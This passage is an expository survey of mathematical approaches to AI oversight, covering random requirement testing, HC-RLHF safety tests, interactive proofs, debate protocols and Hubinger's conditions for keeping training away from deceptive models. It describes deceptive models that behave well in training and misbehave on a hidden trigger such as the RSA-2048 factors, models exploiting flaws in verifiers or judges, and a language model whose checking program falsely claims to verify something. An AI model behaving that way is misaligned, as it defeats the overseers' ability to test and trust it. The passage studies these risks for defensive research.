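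The 5% is the chance that a given bad model passes, not the chance that an accepted model is bad. If a developer submits only bad models, every accepted model will be bad. The theorem also requires the tester to fix the model before drawing the requirements. A developer who submits 20 bad versions in turn, each to a fresh test, has up to a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one accepted. Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee and only raises the number of requirements per test from 60 to 120, but the developer has to plan for this in advance.

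### Training a model to meet every requirement

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua also describe *proxy-boosting*, a way to produce a model that meets its training requirements. A developer trains a model on a weighted average of the requirements, tests it on fresh examples, raises the weights of the requirements it did badly on, and trains another model with the new weights. After many rounds, the developer keeps all the models, and the system picks one at random each time it is used. If the models keep violating a requirement, its weight grows exponentially until it has a large effect on training.

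The proof needs two strong assumptions. The first is that a single model meets almost every requirement in T with margin γ. Conflicting requirements rule this out, as with the user who objects both when the phone rings in meetings and when it misses calls there. The second is that, for any weights, training finds a model whose weighted loss is within some ξ < γ of the best possible. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume this of the learning procedure and do not claim that ordinary neural-network training satisfies it.

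For n requirements, 32·ln((n + 1)/δ)/(γ − ξ)² rounds suffice. Since a loss cannot be negative, a requirement with a threshold of 0.02 allows a margin of at most 0.02. With 100 requirements and δ = 0.05, the procedure would need about 609,000 rounds even with perfect training, and each round trains a model. The guarantee also applies only to the random mixture, not to each model in it. If one model in a hundred drove into every hazard and the others into none, the mixture's collision rate would be 1%, which is within a 2% limit.

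The theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many of these a learner must see before it will do well on unseen ones. Control theorists study a similar problem called scenario decision-making, in which an algorithm samples some constraints and picks a decision that satisfies them all. Berger and Jungers (2025), in *PAC Learnability of Scenario Decision-Making Algorithms*, examine the two best-known conditions under which such a decision will violate few of the unsampled constraints. One limits the complexity of the decisions the algorithm can return, and the other requires that a small subset of the sampled constraints be enough to reconstruct the decision. Berger and Jungers show by counterexample that an algorithm can succeed without either. They also find a condition that every successful algorithm must meet, but some unsuccessful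 ones meet it too. Even in this simpler setting, theorists cannot yet say exactly when satisfying the sampled constraints is enough to ensure that few others are violated, so a fresh test of the finished model remains the safer evidence.

### A safety test for RLHF

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of testing to language models. Its method, HC-RLHF, uses human comparisons to train a reward model that scores helpfulness and a *cost model* that scores harm. It then looks for the most helpful policy whose average cost stays below a threshold τ.

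HC-RLHF sets aside some prompts for a final test and trains on the rest. Training compares many candidate policies on the same prompts, so one of them may look safe by luck. HC-RLHF therefore trains against a pessimistic estimate of the cost, which adds a multiple of its standard deviation. It then uses the reserved prompts to compute an upper confidence bound on the trained policy's average cost. If the bound is at or below τ, HC-RLHF returns the policy. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe.

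Suppose τ = 0 and the policy's costs on 4,000 reserved prompts average −0.1 with a standard deviation of 4. The 90% upper bound is −0.1 + 1.282 × 4/√4,000 = −0.02, so the policy passes. With the same mean and standard deviation from only 1,000 prompts, the bound would be +0.06, and the method would return nothing.

Theorem 4.2 states that the probability that HC-RLHF returns a policy whose average cost exceeds τ is at most δ. The theorem assumes that the average cost on the test prompts follows a normal distribution, which is a good approximation for large samples. If costs are bounded, a different inequality makes this assumption unnecessary. The theorem also assumes that the mix of prompts does not change after deployment, but Chittepu and colleagues note that users may rephrase harmful requests to evade detection.

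How well the theorem protects against harm depends on the cost model. HC-RLHF fits this model with the formula used for ordinary reward models, in which only the difference between two scores matters. Adding 5 to every cost would therefore fit the human comparisons equally well, but it would reclassify many safe policies as unsafe at τ = 0. Safe RLHF, the earlier method on which HC-RLHF builds, uses extra training terms that push harmful replies towards higher costs and harmless ones towards lower costs. HC-RLHF omits these terms, and the comparisons alone do not determine where zero lies on the cost scale. Its constraint also applies to the average cost, so 99 replies with a cost of −1 can offset one with a cost of +50.

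In an experiment with a small language model, δ = 0.1 and 1,000 training prompts, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times and observed no failures. A true failure rate of exactly 10% would produce this result about 4% of the time, so the result fits the theorem but does not establish a rate much below 10%. Every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment never showed the test stopping an unsafe policy. In a single trial at each of five thresholds, HC-RLHF stayed within all of them, while Safe RLHF failed the two strictest. The learned cost model also did the scoring in these experiments, but GPT-4 separately compared the two methods' replies to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's less harmful on 46 and Safe RLHF's on 29, with 25 ties. This suggests that the lower costs are not just an artifact of the cost model, although GPT-4 is not a human overseer either.

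### A driver's test for values

Random testing needs many cases because it assumes nothing about how a model's behaviour in one case relates to its behaviour in another. An earlier paper, *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2020), shows how much such an assumption could reduce the number of cases. It aims to design a kind of driver's test, a short set of questions that tells a human whether a robot shares their values. A robot is called ε-value aligned if, from every possible state, its policy earns within ε of the maximum achievable under the human's reward function. This is a worst-case condition, which random testing could not establish. A test should pass misaligned robots and fail aligned ones only at small, stated rates.

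Their main theorem assumes that the robot is rational, meaning that it always chooses actions that maximise some reward function, and that its reward and the human's are weighted sums of the same known features. Suppose that the features for a delivery robot are minutes saved and near misses. Every shortcut in a town saves either at most 5 minutes per near miss, in which case the human would refuse it, or at least 20, in which case the human would take it. The tester asks the robot about one shortcut that saves exactly 5 minutes per near miss and another that saves exactly 20. If the robot strictly prefers to refuse the first and take the second, its reward must rise with minutes saved, and it must treat a near miss as being as bad as losing between 5 and 20 minutes. These two answers are therefore enough to show that it will agree with the human about every shortcut in the town.

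Brown and colleagues prove that exact tests of a robot's alignment exist if the tester can ask about the robot's rewards, the value it expects from its situation, or its preferences between courses of action. If the tester can only watch what the robot does, an exact test is impossible. However, a tester who can build test environments may need only two to check alignment across an infinite family of environments.

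These results depend on the rationality assumption, which lets the tester infer the robot's behavior from its stated preferences. A language model that gives the right answers about shortcuts but chooses differently when it drives would pass the test even though the theorem doesn't apply to it. A random test of the driving itself doesn't rely on this inference, so it needs thousands of cases and still misses rare ones.

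### Whether the guarantee is circular

The theorems on random testing assume that the test cases are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, argue that a guarantee of learning cannot rest on this assumption. They say a machine learns a true probability, such as the chance of rain tomorrow, only if it meets two conditions. The *Truth Condition* is that its estimate converges to the true probability. The *Assurance Condition* is that the machine can prove this convergence from mathematics and its recorded data, without a general assumption about the data. They regard a machine that meets only the Truth Condition as having made a lucky guess.

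No finite record can prove that data are i.i.d., so a PAC learner has to assume it. Kim and Kang claim that this assumption is circular when the target is the true probability itself. To count its errors, a learner that forecasts rain would have to know on which days its forecast differed from the true chance of rain. Observing the weather doesn't settle this, because it can rain whether the chance was 30% or 90%. According to Kim and Kang, the i.i.d. assumption supplies the missing information by supposing that all the samples come from days with the same true chance, which is what the learner was trying to find out.

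Part of this argument is open to question. Draws can be identically distributed without having the same value. When drawing with replacement from an urn of red and white balls, every draw has the same chance of being red, but the colors can differ. A PAC bound also holds without anyone calculating the true error. The theorem also covers fewer cases than the objection may suggest. For example, a tester who wants to know how often a phone silences hospital calls can see whether it silenced each one, so the target is observable.

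Testing also assumes independence rather than discovering it, but a tester can make the assumption true. Suppose the overseer has a list of 100,000 requirements and picks 60 with a random number generator, allowing repeats. The draws are then independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) because of how the tester made them, so the tester has to trust only the generator. Kim and Kang mention an experiment in which researchers made synthetic data i.i.d. by construction, and they accept that a machine can learn the probability of a sentence in a finite body of text by counting. A random sample from a finite list, unlike a full count, gives only a probable and approximate answer, but it needs no assumption about nature.

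This reply works only for the list. A tester can sample at random from last year's hospital calls but not from next year's. If the hospital gets a new telephone number in January, the phone may silence all its calls, even though the certificate is still true of the calls the tester sampled from. To extend the certificate to future cases, the overseer has to assume that they will resemble the old ones, and Kim and Kang's complaint still applies to that assumption.

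### Who writes the list

The certificate also depends on which requirements are on the list and how often each kind appears. Suppose a list of 1,000 requirements contains 990 variants of "be polite" and ten about dangerous advice. A model that fails all ten and reliably passes the rest violates only 1% of the list and has about a 55% chance (0.99^60) of passing a test of 60 random requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that near-duplicates can leave important aspects of a task unspecified, and that the probability given to each requirement determines its importance. If the overseer already knows which ten requirements matter most, the tester should check them every time rather than leave them to chance.

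In driving, developers already write families of requirements by hand. In doing so, they decide questions on which people may disagree, such as how many collisions are acceptable and how much a smooth ride should count. The mathematical guarantee depends on these decisions and on the loss function but doesn't check them, so a certificate based on a faulty test is still mathematically valid but certifies the wrong property.

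Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could write the list. Given a description of what people want, it could propose requirements, construct cases for them and suggest thresholds. If its instructions stay fixed and each requirement is an independent random output, the generator defines the distribution T, and the theorems apply. A generator that used the model's failures to search for similar ones would probably find more serious problems, but the theorems do not cover a distribution that changes in response to the model. The overseer would also have to check whether the proposed requirements are valid and whether any are missing. If the generator and the model have learned from similar data, they may both miss the same problems, and no number of draws from the generator's list will reveal them.

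## Proofs for an overseer weaker than the model

When a model answers questions that its overseer couldn't answer, the overseer can't tell which answers are wrong. Since the 1980s, complexity theorists have studied a similar problem, which is how someone with a modest computer can check a claim by someone who has a far more powerful one and may be lying. Their solution is the *interactive proof*, in which the weaker party, the *verifier*, questions the stronger party, the *prover*, and then accepts or rejects the claim.

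### Completeness and soundness

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) states the two conditions such a proof must meet. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true claim. *Soundness* means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false claim with probability above a small number s, the *soundness error*, even with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the verifier's program. Both conditions apply to every claim, so they cover rare cases as well as common ones.

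Suppose the prover claims that no square number leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The verifier secretly rolls a die to get a number r and tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover the remainder of r², and on tails the remainder of 3r². The prover has to say how the coin landed. If r is 5, then r² = 25 leaves 4, and 3r² = 75 leaves 5. An honest prover is right every time, because the squares of 1 to 6 leave only 1, 2 or 4, and three times those squares leave only 3, 5 or 6.

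Now suppose the prover makes the same claim about 2, which is false because the square 9 leaves 2. Twice a square leaves 1, 2 or 4, each as often as a square does, so the prover can't tell from the remainder how the coin landed and has to guess. It survives one round with probability 1/2, ten rounds with probability 1/1,024 and twenty with probability about one in a million. With 7 as the divisor, the verifier could check the claim by listing the squares. If the divisor is the product of two secret 300-digit primes, nobody knows a practical way to settle such questions directly, but the proof still takes only a few multiplications per round.

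A human verifier will make mistakes. If the human misrecords 5% of the replies at random and requires all twenty to be correct, an honest prover passes only 36% of the time. Requiring only 16 correct replies raises the honest prover's pass rate to 99.7%, while a prover with a false claim passes 0.6% of the time. More rounds would reduce both kinds of error. But they wouldn't help if the human chose heads and tails out of habit and the prover had learned the habit, because it could then pass every round with a false claim.

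Interactive proofs exist for every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. *Self-Proving Models* (Paradise, 2026) describes this central result, known as IP = PSPACE. The honest prover may, however, need an impractical amount of time. Theorists call a proof *doubly efficient* if the honest prover, as well as the verifier, runs in a reasonable time.

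### Checking a learned rule without learning it

*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) considers a client who pays a company to train a model and wants to check that its error rate is within ε of the best in an agreed hypothesis class. In *PAC verification*, an honest company can convince the client of such a model with probability at least 1 − δ, and a dishonest one can pass off a worse model with probability at most δ. The client draws some labelled cases of its own, but may need fewer to check a model than to learn one.

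If the class contains a perfect rule, the client can check the submitted rule without any argument from the company, by testing it on random cases and accepting it if the error rate is at most 0.9ε. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, a standard inequality gives about 92,000 labelled calls for this test. That is far more than the 231 calls from which the phone with 1,000 candidate rules could learn a rule itself. But the number of test calls doesn't depend on the size of the class, so for large classes testing can take far fewer calls than learning. For C++ programs of up to a billion bits, the learning bound was 14 billion calls.

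Checking is harder when no rule in the class is perfect. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a rule with a 15% error rate may be excellent or poor, depending on how well the other rules in the class do. The client can measure that error rate but doesn't know the best rule's, so the company has to prove that no rule in the class does much better.

For simple classes, the company can do this with a *certificate of loss*. Suppose the phone gives each call an urgency score and rings if the score reaches some threshold. The company points to two groups of calls, each 14% of the total. The user wanted to take the calls in the first group, which all score below 40, and didn't want those in the second, which all score 40 or more. If the threshold is low enough for any call in the first group to ring, every call in the second group rings too. Every threshold therefore gets at least one whole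 group wrong and has an error rate of at least 14%. The client only has to check the sizes of the two groups, which takes a fixed number of samples for a given accuracy.

With a separate threshold for each of d contacts, learning takes a number of samples proportional to d. Goldwasser and colleagues give a checking protocol that needs only about √d samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the client will accept up to twice the best possible error rate plus ε. For 10,000 contacts, that is on the order of 100 samples instead of 10,000. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, prove that checking takes at least on the order of √d samples for any class of *VC dimension* d, where d is the largest number of cases that the rules in the class can label in every possible way.

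Checking can also use data that is easier to collect than the data needed for learning. For some classes, including decision trees, an efficient learner seems to need to choose its own cases and ask for their labels. In a protocol by Goldwasser and colleagues, a client with only random samples can run this learning algorithm by asking the company for the labels. The client mixes in questions whose answers it already knows from its own samples, so a company that lies risks being caught. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) develops general tools for such protocols.

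In other cases, checking a rule takes almost as many samples as learning one, whatever the company tells the client. Goldwasser and colleagues construct a class in which every rule silences exactly half of the possible kinds of call, and then suppose that all calls should ring. The best rule is the one whose silenced kinds make up the smallest share of calls, and to recognise it the client has to find out how common the various kinds are.

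Here the human labels random cases. If the human mislabels 5% of them at random, the gap between any two rules' measured error rates shrinks by 10%. A rule that appears to be within ε of the best is then within 1.11ε, so comparing rules still works. The simple test for a perfect rule no longer works, because a perfect rule would appear to err 5% of the time and fail. If the human's errors follow a pattern, the protocol will certify a rule that reproduces the pattern.

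### Models that prove each answer

PAC verification concerns a rule's average error, but a user with an important question wants to know whether a particular answer is right. Amit and colleagues therefore train a model to prove its answers to a fixed verifier. They call a model *β-Self-Proving* if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on random questions. If the verifier's soundness error is s, the model must answer at least a fraction β − s of these questions correctly. The user also gets assurance about individual answers, because the verifier will probably reject any particular wrong answer, whatever model produced it.

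The test problem was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. A model can prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 by supplying the equation 3 × 30 − 1 × 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 6, so no common divisor exceeds 6. The verifier only has to check that the equation holds and that 6 divides both numbers. No such equation exists for a wrong answer like 3.

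Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters on numbers up to 10,000. Trained only to answer, it was right 99.8% of the time. When they trained it on records of successful proofs, it was right 98.8% of the time but proved only 60.3% of its answers, so a model can evidently learn to give correct answers before it learns to prove them. Further training on its own accepted proofs raised the share it proved to 78.3%, and adding intermediate steps to the original records raised it to 96.0%.

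They also prove that training on successful proofs will produce a model that proves at least a fraction 1 − ε of its answers, on average over training runs. This requires 4C²B²L²/ε² training examples, where C limits the length of the proofs, B the size of the model's parameters and L how quickly its outputs change with them. But the theorem assumes that the probability of reproducing a correct proof is a concave function of the parameters, so that training can't get stuck at a poor solution. Neural networks don't generally have this property. If the assumption failed, the model would prove fewer of its answers, but this wouldn't make the verifier accept wrong ones.

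Soundness depends on a person having written the verifier and proved it sound. A mistake there is worse than a fixed rate of random errors, because training rewards the model for whatever the verifier accepts and may teach it to exploit the mistake. The user must also not let the model write the verifier. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher had a language model map the arguments in a Supreme Court case and write a program to check the map. As printed in their paper, the program outputs a message saying that it has verified the chronological order of the arguments, but it contains no test of that order and would print the same message for any map.

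Some researchers, such as Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, train the verifier as well. Soundness then depends on how training turns out. Paradise analyses a simple version as a game and finds that equilibrium guarantees completeness and soundness if the verifier commits to its strategy first, but not if the prover moves first or both move at once.

### Verifiably acceptable functions

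A greatest common divisor has a precise definition, but often the only standard for an answer is what a trusted person would have said. Suppose an AI that may be hostile builds a model to imitate that person. The person can question the model before deployment but can't review every answer afterwards. Theorists can turn this situation into a game:

- Nature picks a function g, which represents the trusted person's answers, from a class G. It also picks one input x* at random. The human overseer knows neither.
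- The AI hands over a function f from G.
- The human has time n³ to examine f, where n is the length of an input in bits. The human can read f's code, ask for g's answers to chosen inputs and talk to the AI.
- After deployment, the human can no longer consult g. For each input, the human must decide whether to flag f's answer, and may question the AI again.

To win, the human must flag at most 1% of inputs if f equals g and the AI was honest throughout. The human must also flag x* if f gives the wrong answer on it. The class G is *verifiably acceptable* if a human limited to polynomial time can win with probability above 98% against an AI with unlimited computing power.

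The theorem states that G is verifiably acceptable, for all sufficiently large n, if every function in it can be described in n² bits and evaluated in polynomial time. The proof starts with the PAC calculation. The human obtains g's answers to n³ random inputs. G has at most 2^(n²) functions, so very probably every function in G that matches all these answers differs from g on less than a fraction 1/n of inputs. B is the set of these matching functions.

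The human can check f without listing B, which may be too large to list. On at least 99% of inputs, at least 99% of the functions in B agree with g. For each new input x*, the human therefore asks the AI to prove that more than 99% of the functions in B agree with f on x*, and flags x* if the proof fails. When f is wrong on x*, usually at most 1% of the functions in B agree with f there, so the AI would have to prove a false claim to avoid the flag.

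The set lower bound protocol lets the AI prove that a set is large. Suppose B contains 1,000 functions. The human picks a random rule that assigns each function a number from 1 to 1,000, picks a target number, and asks for a function that agrees with f and has that number. If 990 functions agree with f, at least one of them has the target number about 63% of the time. If only ten do, the chance is at most 1%. Repeating the test makes the difference as clear as the human likes, and the human can check any function the AI produces. The AI first has to prove the size of B, which it can do because IP = PSPACE.

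The result has serious practical weaknesses. The human has to keep consulting the AI after deployment, and the AI may have to do extremely hard computations. The theorem also assumes that the dangerous input is random, whereas a hostile AI would choose it, perhaps from the few inputs on which the functions in B disagree. The theorem covers only one bad input, although extending it to several may be easy. The AI might refuse to build a useful f. Finally, the trusted person's answers must have a fairly short description, which "avoid catastrophe" might have even if human values as a whole do not.

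The number of questions is another obstacle. The proof's bound on flagged inputs falls to 1% only when n reaches 10,000, which requires n³, or a trillion, questions. If the person answers even 1% of them at random, g will almost certainly fail to match the recorded answers, and B may be empty. A workable version would have to keep functions that match most of the answers rather than all of them. If the errors are consistent, and the function that reproduces them is simple enough to belong to G, the proof still holds, but its guarantee is then relative to answers that include the mistakes.

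### Debate

A second model that looks for flaws can also help a weak overseer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a programmer model and a reviewer model. The reviewer claims that a function returns a wrong value. The programmer traces through the function, the reviewer disputes one step that calls a software library, and the programmer cites the documentation. The reviewer replies that the system runs a different version of the library. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

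Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In their formal model, two debaters have unlimited computing power and the judge can carry out only short checks. If both debaters play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE. For example, suppose one debater presents a calculation of 1,024 steps and the other says it contains an error. The second debater says which half the error is in, then which quarter, and after ten rounds the judge has only one step to check.

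A judge's errors do more harm if the debaters can predict them. A judge who gets any step wrong at random 1% of the time will decide 1% of these debates wrongly. A panel can reduce random errors further. If five independent judges are each wrong 10% of the time, their majority is wrong only 0.9% of the time. But if the judge always misjudges the same 1% of steps and the critic knows which ones, the critic can win against a correct calculation by steering the debate to one of them. If those steps are scattered at random, a correct calculation of 1,024 steps will contain at least one with a probability above 99.99%.

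Unlimited computing power is also a strong assumption. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, describes protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the problem is. For a long contract, the judge might read only a few sentences. The results extend to judges who answer partly at random. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, which may take a great deal of computation.

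*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) counts how many bits of the debate the judge must read. One debater simulates a long check step by step, the other points to an alleged error, and the judge checks only that step. Twenty bits are enough to point to one of a million steps. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) replaces the two debaters with a single prover and gives doubly efficient proofs for computations that consult an outside source of answers, such as human judgement.

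### When neither debater can find the flaw

Recursive debate takes less work because the debaters expand only the disputed part of the argument. But it can fail when a dishonest debater splits an easy question into hard ones. Suppose a number is the product of two large secret primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that it isn't prime. The dishonest debater says the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that it arose naturally in earlier experiments.

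A debater who truthfully claims that a number is prime can give a better argument than an obfuscated one. Bowers and Ludäscher had a language model prove that 474,397,531 is prime by factoring 474,397,530, the number just before it, into 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and supplying a second number that passes a few arithmetic tests. A skeptic can repeat the tests on a pocket calculator. A protocol that rewards arguments of this kind and penalises obfuscated ones wouldn't need the honest critic to find a hidden flaw.

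In *prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the critic an easier job. The prover, Alice, answers the question and splits her argument into subclaims. The estimator, Bob, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice says whether his estimates are too high or too low and chooses a subclaim to split further. She earns rewards for correctly predicting the direction of inconsistencies between Bob's estimates at successive levels. In the last round, a human judges a basic claim, and Alice earns a reward if she correctly predicted the direction of Bob's error.

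Suppose Alice has included one false subclaim among ten, and neither player knows which one is false. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice chooses is probably true, in which case Bob is off by only 0.1 and Alice gets little reward. The proof shows that Bob can always find estimates that Alice can't reliably tell from the truth, without using too much more computation than she does.

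Bob could also defeat honest arguments by doubting everything, so the protocol requires a condition called *ρ-stability*. A step in an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρp chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most a p chance of being wrong, however the errors are related. Suppose 8 of 12 studies favour a drug. Two of the eight would have to be wrong to remove the majority. If a random two of them are always wrong, the majority is always lost, though each of the eight has only a 1/4 chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4. For a chain of 100 claims that must all be true, ρ is 100, and a 1% doubt about each may be enough to defeat the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three of the coauthors found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it.

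Let d be the number of levels in the argument, and set the largest possible reward in the last round to 1. By Theorem 6.1, an honest Alice can expect a total reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on almost all questions, whatever Bob does, if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim. If Alice is dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to her accuracy divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small tolerance η. This limit holds even if her argument is unstable, so instability can't make a false argument win, though it may make a correct one lose.

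Theorem 6.2 applies this to training. If Alice commits to a strategy first and Bob responds to it, she answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε at any near-equilibrium. With ρ = 2, d = 5 and ε = 0.02, that means above 90%, but only if her arguments are stable and fully answerable on all but one question in 3,200. Training must also reach such an equilibrium, and the theorem doesn't show that it will.

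The theorem's bound on Bob's effort is also high. With five subclaims at each step, it comes to about 42 trillion times the length of the question, before an unspecified constant, while the full argument has only 3,125 basic claims. The bound grows more slowly with depth than the full argument does if ρ² is less than the number of subclaims. The human already benefits in this example, judging one basic claim instead of 3,125.

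But the judge needs to be very accurate. In this example, an honest Alice can count on a reward of only 1/64, or about 1.6% of the largest final reward. A judge who errs at random 1% of the time can shift the expected final reward by up to one percentage point in either direction. An honest Alice can then count on only 0.6%, while an Alice who is always wrong could get up to about 1%, so the theorem no longer guarantees that an honest Alice does better. With ten levels instead of five, even an error rate of 0.1% would be too high.

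### Steps the overseer can judge

The theorems about debate treat the human as an *oracle*, whose answers to basic questions define what counts as correct. So if the phone's user trusts a label that wrongly marks the hospital as spam, even a perfectly honest debate can end with the phone silencing the hospital's calls. Researchers need experiments to find out how often weaker models or people judge the last step of a debate correctly.

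Some questions may not break down into steps that anyone can judge reliably. The Supreme Court case that Bowers and Ludäscher used concerned whether a woman had the right to sue a hotel over its website although she never meant to stay there. The language model's map of the case contained 40 arguments, 52 attacks and 40 relations of support. A program could confirm that all 92 links connected arguments on the map, but a lawyer still had to judge whether one reading of a precedent defeats another, and two competent lawyers might disagree. Bowers and Ludäscher therefore treat such a map as evidence that a position is defensible rather than true.

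## Conditions on the model itself, and whether they can be checked

Some safety researchers want to inspect the model itself and show that it has a property ruling out dangerous behaviour on every input. They prefer this to random tests, which cover only the cases the tester drew, and to interactive proofs, which work only while the overseer keeps questioning the model.

### Acceptable behaviour

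Hubinger's *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) starts from Paul Christiano's two conditions for calling behaviour "acceptable". First, people should be able to be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring a model always to behave acceptably should not make a hard problem "too much harder".

Acceptable behaviour in this sense can be quite poor. A phone that silences the hospital because it misread the number has made an honest mistake, which is acceptable, but silencing its manufacturer so that the user never hears of a replacement is not. A phone that never does anything would always be acceptable, so Christiano also asks for a high average reward.

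Good behaviour in training is weak evidence that a model will never behave unacceptably. Suppose a model has behaved acceptably on n independent inputs, and every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. Hubinger calculates that the chance of at least one unacceptable action on the next m inputs is m/(m + n + 1). After a million acceptable inputs, the chance is about 1% for the next 10,000 inputs and 50% for the next million.

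The calculation also assumes that inputs in training and in use come from the same distribution. A *deceptive* model, which behaves well in training only because this lets it pursue some other goal later, would exploit any difference between them, even one as simple as the date. Christiano's example is a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. Testers can't construct such an input, so no test will expose the model. But if somebody later publishes the factors, the model can recognise them with a single multiplication.

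In ordinary adversarial training, a second system called the adversary searches for inputs on which the model misbehaves, and the developer penalises the model for them. Christiano proposed to relax the adversary's job, so that it only has to describe such an input, for example as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls the description α a *pseudo-input* and gives the model M a penalty of

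P(x fits α) × P(M behaves unacceptably on x, given that x fits α),

where x is a random input after deployment. If one input in 10,000 contains the factors and M misbehaves on 90% of those, the penalty is 0.00009. The adversary looks for the description that makes the product as large as possible. The product never exceeds M's total chance of misbehaving, but it can fall far short. With 100 unrelated triggers of equal weight, a description of one trigger captures only a hundredth of the problem.

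An overseer has to estimate both probabilities without running M on the input, so it must be able to see how M works. In Hubinger's scheme the overseer is an amplified version of M, for instance a human who can consult M. If M is already deceptive, the overseer would be consulting a deceptive model, so Hubinger suggests using an older version of M that people still trust. An overseer who can't see how a model works should stay uncertain and keep the penalty high. The penalty can therefore approach zero only if some model is both capable and transparent enough to convince the overseer, which Hubinger considers the most critical condition.

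### Safe, acceptable and approved

Around 2020, Hubinger put the problem in a more general form, using three yes-or-no properties of a model M:

- S(M): M is not catastrophic, which in the main application means that it is not deceptive.
- A(M): M satisfies the acceptability predicate, which should be easier to check than S.
- O(M): the overseer, having inspected M, thinks that A(M) holds.

O is the overseer's verdict, A is the condition on the model, and S is the safety that the overseer cares about. Hubinger asks for two implications to hold for every model M. The *basic acceptability condition* is that A(M) implies S(M), and the *basic oversight condition* is that S(M) and O(M) together imply A(M). Together, these exclude three of the eight possible combinations of truth values for O, A and S.

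| S: not catastrophic | A: acceptable | O: approved | Do the two conditions allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes. This is the kind of model the developer wants. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes. The overseer turns down an acceptable model. |
| Yes | No | No | Yes. The model is harmless but lacks the property. |
| Yes | No | Yes | No. The oversight condition excludes it. |
| No | Yes | Yes | No. The acceptability condition excludes it. |
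| No | Yes | No | No. The acceptability condition excludes it. |
| No | No | No | Yes. The model is catastrophic and the overseer objects. |
| No | No | Yes | Yes. The model is catastrophic and the overseer approves. |

The conditions thus allow a catastrophic, unacceptable model that the overseer approves. An overseer who approves a model can't use these conditions to infer that it is safe, because the argument would be circular. The oversight condition implies A only for a model already known to satisfy S, and only S follows from A.

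Requiring O(M) to imply A(M) for every model would close this gap. Hubinger thought this requirement was too strong because it calls for an overseer that no deceptive model could fool. He proposed instead to ensure that training never produces a catastrophic model for the overseer to judge.

### Keeping training out of the danger zone

Hubinger divides the five remaining kinds of model into three regions. The *effective* region contains the safe, acceptable and approved models. The *buffer zone* contains the safe models that the overseer doesn't approve, whether or not they are acceptable. The *danger zone* contains every catastrophic model. He then adds three conditions on training:

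- *Safe initialization*: training doesn't start in the danger zone.
- *Buffer condition*: no single training step leads from the effective region to the danger zone.
- *Oversight gradient condition*: in the buffer zone, every step takes the model further from the danger zone.

The guarantee follows by induction. The initial model is outside the danger zone. Suppose the model is still outside it after t steps. If the model is in the effective region, the buffer condition keeps the next step out of the danger zone. If the model is in the buffer zone, the next step takes it further from danger. Either way, the model is still outside after t + 1 steps, and so after any number of steps. S therefore holds throughout, so the oversight condition applies and any model the overseer approves is acceptable.

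The guarantee works only if no model can be safe, unacceptable and approved at the same time. The overseer would have no reason to object to such a model, so nothing would push training away from it, and it might be one step from becoming unsafe.

Catastrophic models that the overseer can detect also belong in the danger zone. Training moves the model in whichever direction most increases the overseer's approval. If the model is deceptive but bad at hiding it, training may make it better at hiding it. The overseer would then see the problem disappear, just as if training had fixed it. Hubinger therefore advises against waiting for deception to appear and then correcting it. He adds that finding no deception today wouldn't show that a model won't become deceptive later.

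The conditions are demanding. Suppose a step can move the model by at most one unit and the buffer zone is five units wide. Inspecting the model every five steps will always find it before it reaches the danger zone, but inspecting it every ten steps may not. Hubinger also notes that a small change in a network's weights could cause a large change in the model, and that a buffer may vanish as models improve. A weak model that turns deceptive may give itself away for a while, whereas a competent one might hide its deception immediately. Training steps are also partly random, so a condition on every step can hold only approximately. If each step had an independent one-in-a-million chance of breaking a condition, a run of 100,000 steps would have about a 9.5% chance of at least one break.

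Safe initialization is plausible for a network with random weights, because deception requires some understanding of the training process. It is less certain for RLHF, which usually starts from a language model that has already learned a lot about the world. To get the guarantee for such a system, a developer would have to start the inspections long before humans first compare its outputs.

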